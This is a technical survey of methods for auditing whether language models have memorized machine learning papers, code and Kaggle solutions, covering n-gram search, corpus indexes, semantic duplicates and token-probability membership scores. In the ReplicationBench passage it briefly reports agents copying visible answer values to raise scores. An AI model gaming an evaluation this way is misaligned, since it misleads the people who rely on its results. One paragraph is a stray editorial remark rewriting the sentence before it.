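# Detecting memorization of machine learning papers, code and competition solutions in language models

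## What an audit for memorization must establish

Large language models learn from web text, which includes machine learning papers, their code and write-ups by winners of data science competitions. Researchers use the same papers and competitions to test AI agents, which are language models that run code and work through a task over many steps. An agent may have to replicate a paper or compete in a past contest on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. A good score can then come from skill, memory of a published answer, or both. In an audit for memorization, researchers try to tell these apart, usually without access to the training data.

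A medal in an old Kaggle competition does not by itself show whether an agent worked out its solution or remembered one. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 such competitions into a benchmark for agents and awards medals by Kaggle's own rule. One of them is APTOS 2019, in which competitors graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. It drew 2,928 teams, according to Albumentations' *APTOS 2019 Blindness Detection*, which also links to several winning solutions. In a field of that size, an agent earns at least a bronze by finishing in the top 10%, or roughly the first 290 places. But the leading notebooks (documents that mix code, results and commentary) have been public for years, and the model behind the agent may well have trained on them.

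Such medals have become common. The best agent that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. On the benchmark's 22 easiest tasks, the system in *MLExpert* (2026) won a medal 72.7% of the time.

### Four separate questions

To explain the APTOS medal, an auditor has to find out whether the winning write-up was in the model's training data, whether the model can reproduce it, whether the model recalls the facts that decided the contest (such as the winner's method or final settings), and whether the agent used those facts in this run. Each question needs its own evidence, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

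Exposure means that the document, or a near copy of it, was in the model's training data. An exposed document is called a member, and any other a non-member. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) define exposure formally. A model M has seen a text x if its training data contains some text x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1, where b is the researcher's chosen rule for when two texts count as the same. A reworded summary of the winning post counts as a copy under a loose rule but not under a strict one, so two auditors can agree on what the training data contains and still disagree about exposure. It is sensible to choose the rule before starting the audit.

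A model has memorized a training document if it holds specific content from the document that it could not have predicted without seeing it. This is a stronger condition than exposure, which often does not lead to memorization. In their review of 50 papers, Fu and colleagues describe several experiments in which models reproduced text word for word only after seeing it repeatedly, and in which reproduction was more likely with larger models and longer prompts. A model may be unable to recite any part of a notebook that occurs once in a very large corpus.

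A model can also recite part of a text without having memorized the part that matters, such as the answer to a test question. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One question contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model receives "Jerica is" and supplies the rest exactly, it has very likely trained on the question. The name Louis is the strongest evidence, because nothing in the prompt would let a model derive it. But the completion is only part of the question, so it doesn't show whether the model has also memorized the answer.

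A model that can recall a solution may not use it. It might describe the APTOS winner's method when asked, while an agent running on that model never connects its task with the contest, or spends its time on something else. Chan and colleagues tested whether recognizing a competition helped by rewriting all 75 competition descriptions to hide where they came from. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones. If it had been recognizing contests and reusing remembered solutions, it should have won fewer medals with the disguised descriptions. But these figures are averages, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so they could miss the effect of a few remembered solutions. The result also comes from one model, which is now old.

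An agent can also use a published solution that its model never memorized. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a system that turns gold-medal notebooks and write-ups into advice for agents. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test built on astrophysics papers, models could state the answers from memory less than 9% of the time. When the researchers left the key values visible in the manuscript, some agents raised their scores by 15 to 20% or more by copying them. An auditor who saw only those scores might mistake the copying for memorization.

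### Recall or reinvention

The APTOS 2019 retina task shows how hard it is to establish that a model used a memorized solution. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents 24 hours on each of 30 old Kaggle tasks. Their own simple agent had an overall medal rate of 62.5% with GLM 5.2 and 60.0% with Kimi K3, both open-weight models. On the retina task, runs with both models arrived at soft pseudo-labelling, in which the agent trains a group of networks, lets them predict the unlabelled test images, and then retrains using the predicted probabilities as labels instead of a single hard grade for each image.

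Brilliantov and colleagues describe the runs' shared use of soft pseudo-labels as independent convergence. The runs were independent of each other, but the human winner had also used soft pseudo-labels and explained them in a public post, so both models may have learned the technique from that post. None of the other agent designs in the comparison used the technique on this task, which is some evidence against recall, because they ran on the same two models and could have recalled the same post. The evidence doesn't settle the question, since pseudo-labelling appears in many Kaggle solutions and a model could know it as a common technique without having memorized anything about this contest.

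The last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled. It should read, "That evidence is not decisive, since many Kaggle solutions use pseudo-labelling and a model could have learned it as a common technique without memorizing anything about this contest."

Comparing code cannot rule out memorization, because an agent can learn a strategy from a post without copying any code. Brilliantov and colleagues checked their agent's code against 1,350 human solutions and flagged no copying. They also argue that a model with memorized solutions should do nearly as well in a single reply as in a long working session, and the single replies did much worse. This is evidence against recitation of complete solutions, but it is little evidence against remembered strategies, which would still need hours of training and debugging.

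Contamination is exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions that may raise a model's score on that benchmark. Fu and colleagues use the word for the overlap itself, whereas Chan and colleagues adopt a definition in which it means the inflated score. The size of the inflation is often unknown. *AgentGA* (2026), which evaluates agents on public Kaggle contests, notes that even comparing two systems on the same model does not remove the problem, because one may exploit prior knowledge better than the other.

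### The materials and their copies

A piece of work usually exists in several forms. A paper has its formatted text and often its LaTeX source, the markup that produces it, and the same equation looks quite different in each. Papers also overlap heavily with one another. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked for non-members to compare with the training data of OLMo 2, a model with a fully open corpus. They rejected any candidate that shared 20% or more of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) with that corpus, which eliminated every candidate from the preprint server arXiv.

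Code spreads when people copy whole repositories and when they borrow parts of each other's work. *kaggle aptos2019 blindness detection*, a repository with an 11th-place solution, is also available at another address through a proxy site. *43th place (top2%) Solution for Kaggle APTOS 2019 Blindness Detection* credits its image preprocessing to another competitor's notebook. An agent's code may therefore match a winner's because both drew on the same earlier source.

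Notebooks also circulate in bulk through Meta-Kaggle and Meta-Kaggle-Code, which Kaggle maintains. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) uses these datasets to reconstruct how people's solutions developed. It also warns that top competitors often keep their notebooks private until the deadline, so the most valuable material tends to appear last.

Discussion posts change form the most. *Learn from APTOS 1st Place Winner* is one reader's notes on the winning post, which keep the method but omit much of the wording. *APTOS 2019 28th place solution* (Maxwell, 2019) presents a solution as slides, and *all_write_ups* (Abirate, 2024) collects Kaggle write-ups into a downloadable dataset. A search for the original sentences would miss some of these copies.

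Memorized dataset rows are easy to overlook. Kaggle often withholds its test answers even after a contest ends, and in those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data. The answers to the new test may therefore be in a file that anyone could download. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's Titanic dataset, and it reproduced several more.

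### How exposure leaves a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the preceding tokens. A token probability, as used here, is the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next in the document. Training raises these probabilities on the training text, so unusually high values can hint that the document was in the training data, but they can also mean that the text was easy to predict.

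Most of this learning happens in pretraining, when the model is trained on a very large body of web pages, papers and code. Post-training follows, with instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Exposure can occur at either stage. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes turning ended Kaggle competitions into graded tasks for a machine learning agent, and *MLExpert* describes fine-tuning a model on records of other agents' work on Kaggle-style tasks. Such training can expose a model to a competition and someone's solution to it, even if the winner's notebook was never in the training data.

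The training cutoff is the date at which the training text ends. A document that first appeared after the cutoff is a non-member, provided that post-training used no material from after that date. An earlier date is much weaker evidence that a document is a member, since no corpus contains everything.

### What the auditor can see

The most direct evidence is the training corpus, but auditors seldom have it. Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data. The next best evidence comes from access to token probabilities. Shi and colleagues call this grey-box access because the auditor sees the model's output statistics but not its internal weights. Many commercial services return only text, but an auditor can still ask questions and request continuations.

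Sometimes an auditor has only an agent's finished code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without a trace, an auditor cannot tell what the agent read while it worked.

| Method | Least access needed | What it can show | What it leaves open |
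|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the training text | Training corpus | Exposure | Whether the model retained anything |
| Scores from token probabilities | Token probabilities | Signs of exposure | Whether the text was merely predictable |
| Completion probe: supply the start of a document and compare the continuation | Text output | Memorized wording | Exposure that left no wording behind |
| Choice between an original passage and paraphrases | Text output | Signs of exposure to a collection | Whether one given document was a member |
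| Questions about results, settings and winning methods | Text output | Recall of decisive facts | Whether the agent used them |
| Comparison with public solutions | Finished code | Signs of copying in the run | Reuse of a strategy in new code |

### How often a detector is wrong

An auditor without access to the training data must use membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a document was in that data. A detector computes a score s(x) for each document x and flags x as a member if the score reaches a threshold λ.

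AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Real detectors often do worse. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods on OLMo 2, with members and non-members matched in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality, and the best method averaged 0.68. Removing the matching changed AUCs by as much as 0.42. A published AUC is therefore of little use unless you know which documents were used to compute it.

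Whether the detector flags a particular paper depends on the threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

If a detector with a true-positive rate of 15% and a false-positive rate of 5% is run on 100 member papers and 100 non-member papers, it flags 15 members and 5 non-members. Three quarters of its flags are correct, but the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that a paper is a non-member. Of the 180 unflagged papers, 85 are members, or 47%, compared with 50% before the test.

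With the same detector, the chance that a flagged or unflagged paper is a member depends on how many members the collection contains. If only 20 of the 200 papers are members, the detector flags 3 of them along with 9 non-members, so three quarters of its flags are wrong. If 180 are members, which may be more realistic for famous papers and old Kaggle solutions, it flags 27 members and one non-member. Of the 172 papers it leaves unflagged, 153 were in the training data.

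## Searching the training text for a paper, repository or notebook

When a developer has published a model's training data, an auditor can search it directly for a given document. The usual measure is n-gram overlap, the share of the document's short token sequences that also occur in the corpus. This is easy to compute, but a high overlap does not always mean that the corpus contains the document, because papers and notebooks have a good deal of text in common with other papers and notebooks.

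### From a document to an overlap score

The auditor first normalizes the text to remove differences that don't matter. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open training dataset, describes a typical procedure, which converts variant Unicode characters to a standard form, lowercases the text, splits it into tokens and drops common English words. The corpus has to go through the same steps, or a difference in capitalization will hide a match.

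Next, the auditor cuts the document into overlapping n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. With n = 3, "we train the network twice" gives "we train the", "train the network" and "the network twice". A document of L tokens has L − n + 1 of them. The auditor looks each one up in an index of the corpus and computes

η = (n-grams that occur in the corpus at least once) / (all n-grams in the document).

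The last step is to compare η with a threshold. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same formula with 50-character strings, one starting at each word. They call a text clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. Other rules are much stricter. *Tmax* (2026), which describes training data for command-line agents, flags a task if a single 13-gram matches.

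The same matches can give different scores depending on how they are counted. If two separate 8-grams match, one rule in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) counts two n-grams, another counts the 16 tokens they cover, and a third uses only the longest match. For a paper, the longest match is often the easiest to interpret, because forty consecutive words from a method section are unlikely to match by chance. Differences in method also make published rates hard to compare. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that two well-known analyses, of GPT-3's training data and of the web corpus C4, used different n-gram lengths and normalization.

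### Indexes for trillions of words

Reading a whole corpus for every n-gram would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. The suffixes of "banana", in order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". "Ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two suffixes that begin with it are next to each other in the list. The search engine therefore only has to find the first and last matching entries, by repeatedly halving the list, and their positions in the list give the count.

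The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the order. Liu and colleagues built one for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single machine. It counts an n-gram of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. Their indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in all.

A suffix-array index is several times the size of the text, so storage becomes an obstacle for larger collections. Xu and colleagues' Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index instead, which keeps only a sample of the suffix array and a rearranged copy of the text. To make this copy, the system sorts the suffixes alphabetically and lists the character that comes just before each one. This puts similar characters next to each other, so the copy compresses well. The rearrangement is also reversible, so the engine can recover the original text and the suffix-array entries that were not stored.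 A search works backwards through the query. For "ana", the engine finds the range of suffixes that start with "a", uses it to find the range for "na", and then does the same for "ana". The size of the final range is the number of times "ana" appears in the text.

The resulting index is only 44% of the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. Queries are slow, though. Counting a string of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds, and retrieving a passage of 3,000 characters can take up to 4.5 seconds.

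They then searched for up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, 27.7% of items from the general-knowledge test MMLU were dirty, as were 32.6% from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The highest figure was 40.1%, for the reading test SQuAD. However, the researchers searched for the passage and not the question in reading tests, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match doesn't show that the question was in the corpus.

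Coding benchmarks looked much cleaner. In a January 2025 web crawl, one of 500 problems from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, was dirty. None of the 880 problems from LiveCodeBench was dirty, but 188 were suspicious, so a lower threshold would have counted many more problems as dirty.

Reading the page around a match also makes the match more informative. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort the dirty benchmark items by what the matching document contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 10.9% appeared without the answer, and 1% were false positives. In the January 2025 crawl, 30.2% lacked the answer. The same check on a research paper would separate copies that include its results from copies of only the abstract.

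### How n and the threshold decide the verdict on a paper

If n is too small, nearly everything matches. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter for malicious prompts, reports that a rule based on runs of four characters removed 92–96% of the candidate training rows and had to be replaced. If n is too large, a single changed word stops many n-grams from matching, and short texts contain no n-grams. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) recommends considering the length of the text when choosing n.

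A measurement by Liu and colleagues helps in choosing the match length. They took documents from outside a corpus of 360 billion tokens and, at each position, found the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the corpus. The median was six tokens, so about half of the 6-grams in text from outside the corpus also occur in it. Newer corpora are more than ten times as large.

Suppose an auditor has a paper of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 of them references, and searches two corpora for it. The first contains the paper, but conversion from PDF has changed one token in every 25 through broken hyphens, misread symbols and page headers. The second lacks the paper but contains all of its references in other papers' bibliographies.

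Each changed token breaks the n n-grams that contain it, so (25 − n)/25 of the prose still matches: 76% for n = 6, 48% for n = 13 and 20% for n = 20. For n = 6, the example assumes that half of the remaining prose matches by chance, in line with Liu and colleagues' measurement. The example leaves out longer chance matches, which are rarer.

| n | Paper in corpus | Paper not in corpus | In corpus, references removed | Not in corpus, references removed |
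|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 60% | 88% | 50% |
| 13 | 58% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| 20 | 36% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

At a 50% threshold on the full text, n = 6 flags the paper in both corpora, n = 13 flags it only in the corpus that contains it, and n = 20 misses it. An 80% threshold misses it at n = 13 and n = 20. At 20%, the references alone are enough to flag a paper that the corpus does not contain. Shi and colleagues used the same 20% threshold for OLMo-Detect, so shared references may explain why they had to reject some of the arXiv papers.

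In this example, n = 13 works well once the references are removed, with 48% against 0%. Real papers will show some background overlap, which the auditor can estimate by running the same search on a similar paper that appeared after the corpus was complete.

Licence headers inflate the overlap for code, as references do for papers. If a file has an 80-word header and 120 words of code, a match on the header alone gives an overlap of 40%. *MixtureVitae* uses pattern rules to filter out stock phrases, and an auditor can remove headers, import lines and notebook templates in the same way.

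Equations cause the opposite error, because the same formula looks different in LaTeX and in text extracted from a PDF. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a training corpus that contains both forms. Its developers took arXiv papers as LaTeX source and also converted millions of academic PDFs to plain text, turning tables into HTML and removing web addresses. A search for the LaTeX version of a paper could miss most of its equations and tables in the PDF version. It is safer to search for both versions and score the prose separately.

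### Which open corpora include papers and notebooks

Several open corpora come with descriptions of the papers they contain. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 3.95 million documents from arXiv and 38.8 million from peS2o, a collection of academic papers, in OLMo 2's corpus. The arXiv papers in Olmo 3's corpus end in April 2023 and its academic PDFs in December 2024, so a paper from 2024 could be in that corpus only as a PDF or a web page. Both corpora include code from GitHub, but neither lists Kaggle notebooks as a separate source.

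Kaggle notebooks appear in the training data of StarCoder 2, an open code model. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), its developers started with 3.6 million Python notebooks from Kaggle's own public release and removed broken files, template text and near-duplicates, which left 580,000. The release has no output cells, so a notebook's printed validation score would be missing unless its author also typed it into the commentary. When the developers could download the dataset that a notebook loaded, they added its column names and four sample rows, so StarCoder 2 could have memorized rows of Kaggle data.

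An auditor's conclusions also depend on which version of a corpus they search. Olmo 3's developers collected a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and trained on a mix of about 6 trillion from it. They used only part of the web text but repeated the arXiv papers, which went from 3.95 million documents in the pool to 9.1 million in the mix. A web page found only in the pool may not have been used to train the model.

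Two free services let anyone search some of these collections. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* covers the training data of several OLMo 2 models and older corpora such as RedPajama and the Pile. It can look for two phrases within 100 tokens of each other, which helps find a rewritten post that still mentions both "APTOS" and "pseudo-labelling". But if either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the service checks only a sample by default, so a count of zero can be wrong. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* covers DCLM-baseline, the Pile and seven monthly crawls from 2025 by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its searches are case-sensitive.

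### Stand-ins for a closed model's data

When a model's training data is secret, the auditor can search public collections that its developer may also have used. Common Crawl can stand in for web pages and blog posts, and the arXiv portions of open corpora can stand in for papers. For code, the auditor can search The Stack, which has two versions. According to *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), the first covers public GitHub repositories from 2015 to 2022 with permissive licences. The second adds files with no licence but still leaves out copyleft code, whose licences require derived works to stay open. A competitor's APTOS repository with no licence could therefore appear only in the second version. Kaggle's public notebook release is the best stand-in for notebooks, but not for the discussion posts in which many winners explain their methods.

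A hit shows that the text was publicly available in a form that developers commonly collect, but not that the developer of the model being tested kept it. Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. Many of the discarded documents were copies of pages that were kept, but quality filters removed others entirely. Developers may also delete text that overlaps with benchmarks, although these filters are designed to catch test questions and would probably leave most papers and winning solutions in place.

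A miss is even weaker evidence. The developer may have run its own crawler, licensed private data or collected a later version of the page. Common Crawl may have skipped the site, and the search string may differ from the page by one character. A stand-in corpus can establish a plausible route to exposure. If ten distinctive sentences from a winner's post all appear in crawls that predate the model, exposure becomes much more likely, and the auditor has good reason to test the model itself.

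### Copies that exact search misses

Forks, which are copies of a repository or notebook that other people have made and often changed, are very common on Kaggle. StarCoder 2's developers removed 78% of their cleaned notebooks as near-duplicates. The notebook they kept from each group may not be the original. The same is true of mirrored web pages in Olmo 3's data, because its developers kept the most recently crawled copy from each group. It is therefore better to search for a document's content than for its address or author. In a fork, a few unusual function names or long comments are more likely to be unchanged than the whole file.

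Approximate search can find passages with small edits. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents words as vectors, with similar vectors for words with similar meanings. It builds possible matches one word at a time and keeps only those that occur in the corpus. On seven benchmarks, exact search of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus flagged 338 of 2,564 items. Approximate search flagged another 36, and manual checks confirmed 29 of them. One benchmark question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contained the same question with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

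The small number of additions suggests that exact search already finds most copies that are nearly word for word. It is weak evidence about thorough rewrites, because the engine compares texts word by word and cannot match even "U.S." with "United States". Overlap searches also miss translations, as *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* acknowledges. Numbers and code usually stay the same in translation, so an auditor could search for a line of code or an unusual list of settings.

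### Semantic duplicates

A semantic duplicate is a training text with the same substance as a test item but different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for such texts. They used a broad definition, counting a training text if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

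The researchers took 1% of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, then retrieved the texts whose vectors were closest to each benchmark item's vector. For two programming benchmarks, they then used one language model to classify whether the closest matches were duplicates and a second to recheck the pairs the first had flagged.

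A check of the 100 closest matches in each dataset found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Most filters that developers have disclosed match n-grams or strings, with n between 10 and 20 where they report it.

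Spiesberger and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data. But the rates could also be too high. In a manual check, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated texts would produce five or six false duplicates, and one is enough to count a problem as contaminated. The 76% therefore depends heavily on how well the second model caught these mistakes.

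The broad definition matters even more when checking whether a model has seen a particular document. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts shared only an algorithm and posed different problems. For example, a one-line C function for the volume of a sphere counts as a duplicate of an MBPP exercise, although it isn't a copy. Restatements, paraphrases and translations, including into another programming language, made up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. For a Kaggle solution, matches of these kinds, such as a reader's notes on a winner's post, would point to that particular post.

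Semantic duplicates of benchmark questions can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded versions of 125 murder-mystery puzzles from the MuSR benchmark. They tested the models on 125 other puzzles from the benchmark. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the duplicates. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

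The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so they chose the number of duplicates to match the rate they had estimated for MBPP. The experiment therefore shows what contamination at that rate could do, but it does not measure the effect of contamination on Olmo 3's published scores. Exposure to a benchmark also does not always raise scores. Olmo 3's developers found all of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, in data they had planned to use, and the model did better on it after they removed the leaked questions.

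## Scoring a document by the probabilities a model gives its words

When an auditor cannot search the training text, the model's token probabilities may help show whether a document was in it, since they should be higher for a document the model was trained on than for a similar one it was not. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open-weight model, and some commercial services return them too.

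For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the model gives 10,000 probabilities, which the auditor must reduce to a single score. The choice of score matters because most of the probabilities reflect the model's general knowledge of English or Python, and only a few depend on whether it has seen this document.

### Averages and perplexity

Let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be the probabilities of a document's N tokens. The familiarity score is their plain average:

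F = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Most other scores start from the average log-probability, which uses natural logarithms:

L = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Perplexity is exp(−L). A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Because perplexity depends only on L, low perplexity and high L are the same evidence of exposure. The geometric mean of the probabilities, exp(L), ranks documents in the same order as L, but the familiarity score can rank them differently.

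Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The first three might be stock words and the last a validation score that only the author could know. Training on the text then raises the last probability to 0.1. The table compares this text, before and after training, with a second text whose four tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Its last row gives the average log-probability of the least likely 25% of tokens, which here is one token.

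| Score | Last token at 0.001 | Last token at 0.1 | All tokens at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity score | 0.675 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Average log-probability | −1.81 | −0.65 | −0.69 |
| Geometric mean | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Min-25% | −6.91 | −2.30 | −0.69 |

The one informative token becomes a hundred times more likely, yet the familiarity score rises by only 0.025. It would rise as much if the probability of each easy token went from 0.9 to 0.933. A familiarity score therefore depends mostly on how many easy tokens a document contains and how easy they are.

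Averaging log-probabilities has the opposite weakness, because one very unlikely token can dominate the result. In the first column, the last token contributes 96% of the total log-probability. If that token were a misread symbol from a PDF instead of a validation score, the low average would reflect a conversion error.

### Correcting for predictable text

One correction for text that is merely easy to predict uses zlib, a standard compression program, which shortens repetitive text more than varied text. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, define the score as

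zlib score = total log-probability / compressed size

A higher score (closer to zero) suggests exposure. Suppose a repetitive list of settings has a total log-probability of −150 and compresses to 60 bytes, while a paragraph with as many tokens has a total of −200 and compresses to 160 bytes. The list has the higher log-probability, but dividing by compressed size gives the paragraph the higher zlib score, −1.25 against −2.5. For documents of different lengths, the total works better than the average because it grows with length, as compressed size does.

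Compressing a document with zlib detects only repetition within that document. A licence header that appears once in a file compresses about as poorly as original prose, even if it appears thousands of times in the model's training data.

A reference model can correct for that kind of predictability as well. It should resemble the audited model as closely as possible but should not have trained on the suspect document. The score is

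reference ratio = perplexity under the audited model / perplexity under the reference model

and a low ratio suggests exposure. In the four-token example, suppose the audited model gives the last token 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.001. The easy tokens cancel out and the ratio is 0.32. If both models give it 0.1, the ratio is 1, and the high probability is no longer evidence of exposure.

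Such a reference model is hard to find. The version in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a smaller model trained on the same data. If that data included the document, both models trained on it, so the ratio can detect only what the larger model memorized and the smaller one did not. A smaller model is also worse at predicting most text, which pushes the ratio below 1 even for non-members. The auditor therefore has to compare a document's ratio with the ratios of similar documents.

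Other corrections compare the document with altered copies of itself. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes a method called Neighbor, in which a second model replaces some of the words. If the original is much more probable than the altered copies, the audited model may have memorized its exact wording. A test that needs less compute converts the text to lower case and compares its perplexity with the original's. This test works poorly on code, because lowercasing breaks class names and constants, which raises perplexity whether or not the model has seen the file.

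### Scores from the least likely tokens

An unseen paper usually contains some names, numbers and turns of phrase that a model could not anticipate. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) proposes that a member should contain fewer such surprises, and introduces a score that ignores all the other tokens:

Min-K% = average of log pₜ over the k% of tokens with the lowest pₜ

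A higher score suggests that the model was exposed to the document during training. With k = 20, a common choice, the score for a paper of 10,000 tokens uses only the 2,000 least likely tokens. This removes the influence of tokens that are easy to predict, but it gives more weight to conversion errors and random strings. A simply written paper that was not in the training data can also score high because it contains few unlikely tokens.

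Min-K%++ adjusts each log-probability for what the model expected at that position. The formula in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) is

zₜ = (log pₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions at that position. The document's score is the average of the lowest k% of these values. The idea is that a token that is more probable than most of its alternatives may be familiar even if its probability is low.

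A token with probability 0.001 can therefore have very different z values. If the model gives the remaining 0.999 to one other token, z is −31.6. If it gives 500 tokens 0.001 each and 5,000 tokens 0.0001 each, as it might at the start of an unfamiliar surname, a token with 0.001 is among the most likely and z is +1. Calculating z requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so a service that returns only the top few tokens is not enough.

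Two related scores also use the probabilities the model gives to other possible tokens. Gap-K% measures how far the actual token's probability falls below that of the model's top prediction. SURP finds positions where the model was confident but the actual token was unlikely, and averages the log-probabilities of those tokens.

These refinements do not always improve on a plain average. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages from its training data. They generated 20 candidates for the next 50 tokens of each passage and used each score to select one. In their best generation setting, they selected the exact continuation for 50.8% of passages with plain log-probability, 51.0% with Min-K% and 47.3% with Min-K%++. When they used the scores to judge whether the candidate with the highest log-probability was correct, the AUCs were 0.83,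 0.84 and 0.56 respectively.

The Min-K%++ formula may partly explain the method's poor result, because its value, z, falls as the model becomes more certain of the correct token. This is a drawback for detecting memorized text. For example, if the model gives probability to only two tokens and the correct one follows, z is 0.33 when that token had a probability of 0.9, but only 0.03 when it had 0.999. The test also differs from an audit of a real document, because the model generated the incorrect candidates itself and they were already fairly predictable to it.

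### Adding text before the document

Another group of tests measures how a document's probabilities change when other text comes first. ReCaLL uses a prefix of known non-members, such as papers from after the training cutoff:

ReCaLL = log-probability of the document after the prefix / log-probability of the document alone

Both numbers are negative, so a prefix that changes a document's total from −200 to −220 gives a score of 1.10, and one that changes it to −190 gives 0.95. A higher score suggests that the document was in the training data. The theory is that unfamiliar text interferes more with recall of a memorized document than with predictions of a new one. An extension called Con-ReCaLL also uses a prefix of documents known to be in the training data, which are harder to find when that data is secret.

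In the candidate-checking test by Al Sahili and colleagues, ReCaLL reached an AUC of 0.69. A variant of their own did best, at 0.88. It measures how much more probable a continuation is after the true opening than on its own. An auditor could apply the same idea to a paper by scoring a paragraph with and without the text that precedes it, although any coherent paper would show some increase, even one the model had not memorized.

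Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced CoDeC, which tests a whole collection, such as a benchmark or a set of winners' posts. For each text x, the auditor computes its average log-probability alone and again after another text chosen at random from the same collection. The difference is

Δ(x) = L(x after the other text) − L(x alone)

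and the score for a collection of N texts is

CoDeC = (number of texts with Δ(x) < 0) / N

If the added text makes 85 out of 100 posts less probable, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues reason that an example from an unfamiliar collection teaches the model something about the collection's style and vocabulary, which makes the other texts easier to predict. A model already trained on the collection has little to learn from the example, which may also disrupt what the model has memorized. They treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous.

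The comparison used 13 models with known training data, from 410 million to 56 billion parameters. It measured how well each score separated collections in that data from collections published later. CoDeC had an AUC of 0.999, the zlib score 0.896, Min-K% 0.785 and plain log-probability 0.757. These figures are for whole collections, so they do not show how well any of the scores would classify a single paper.

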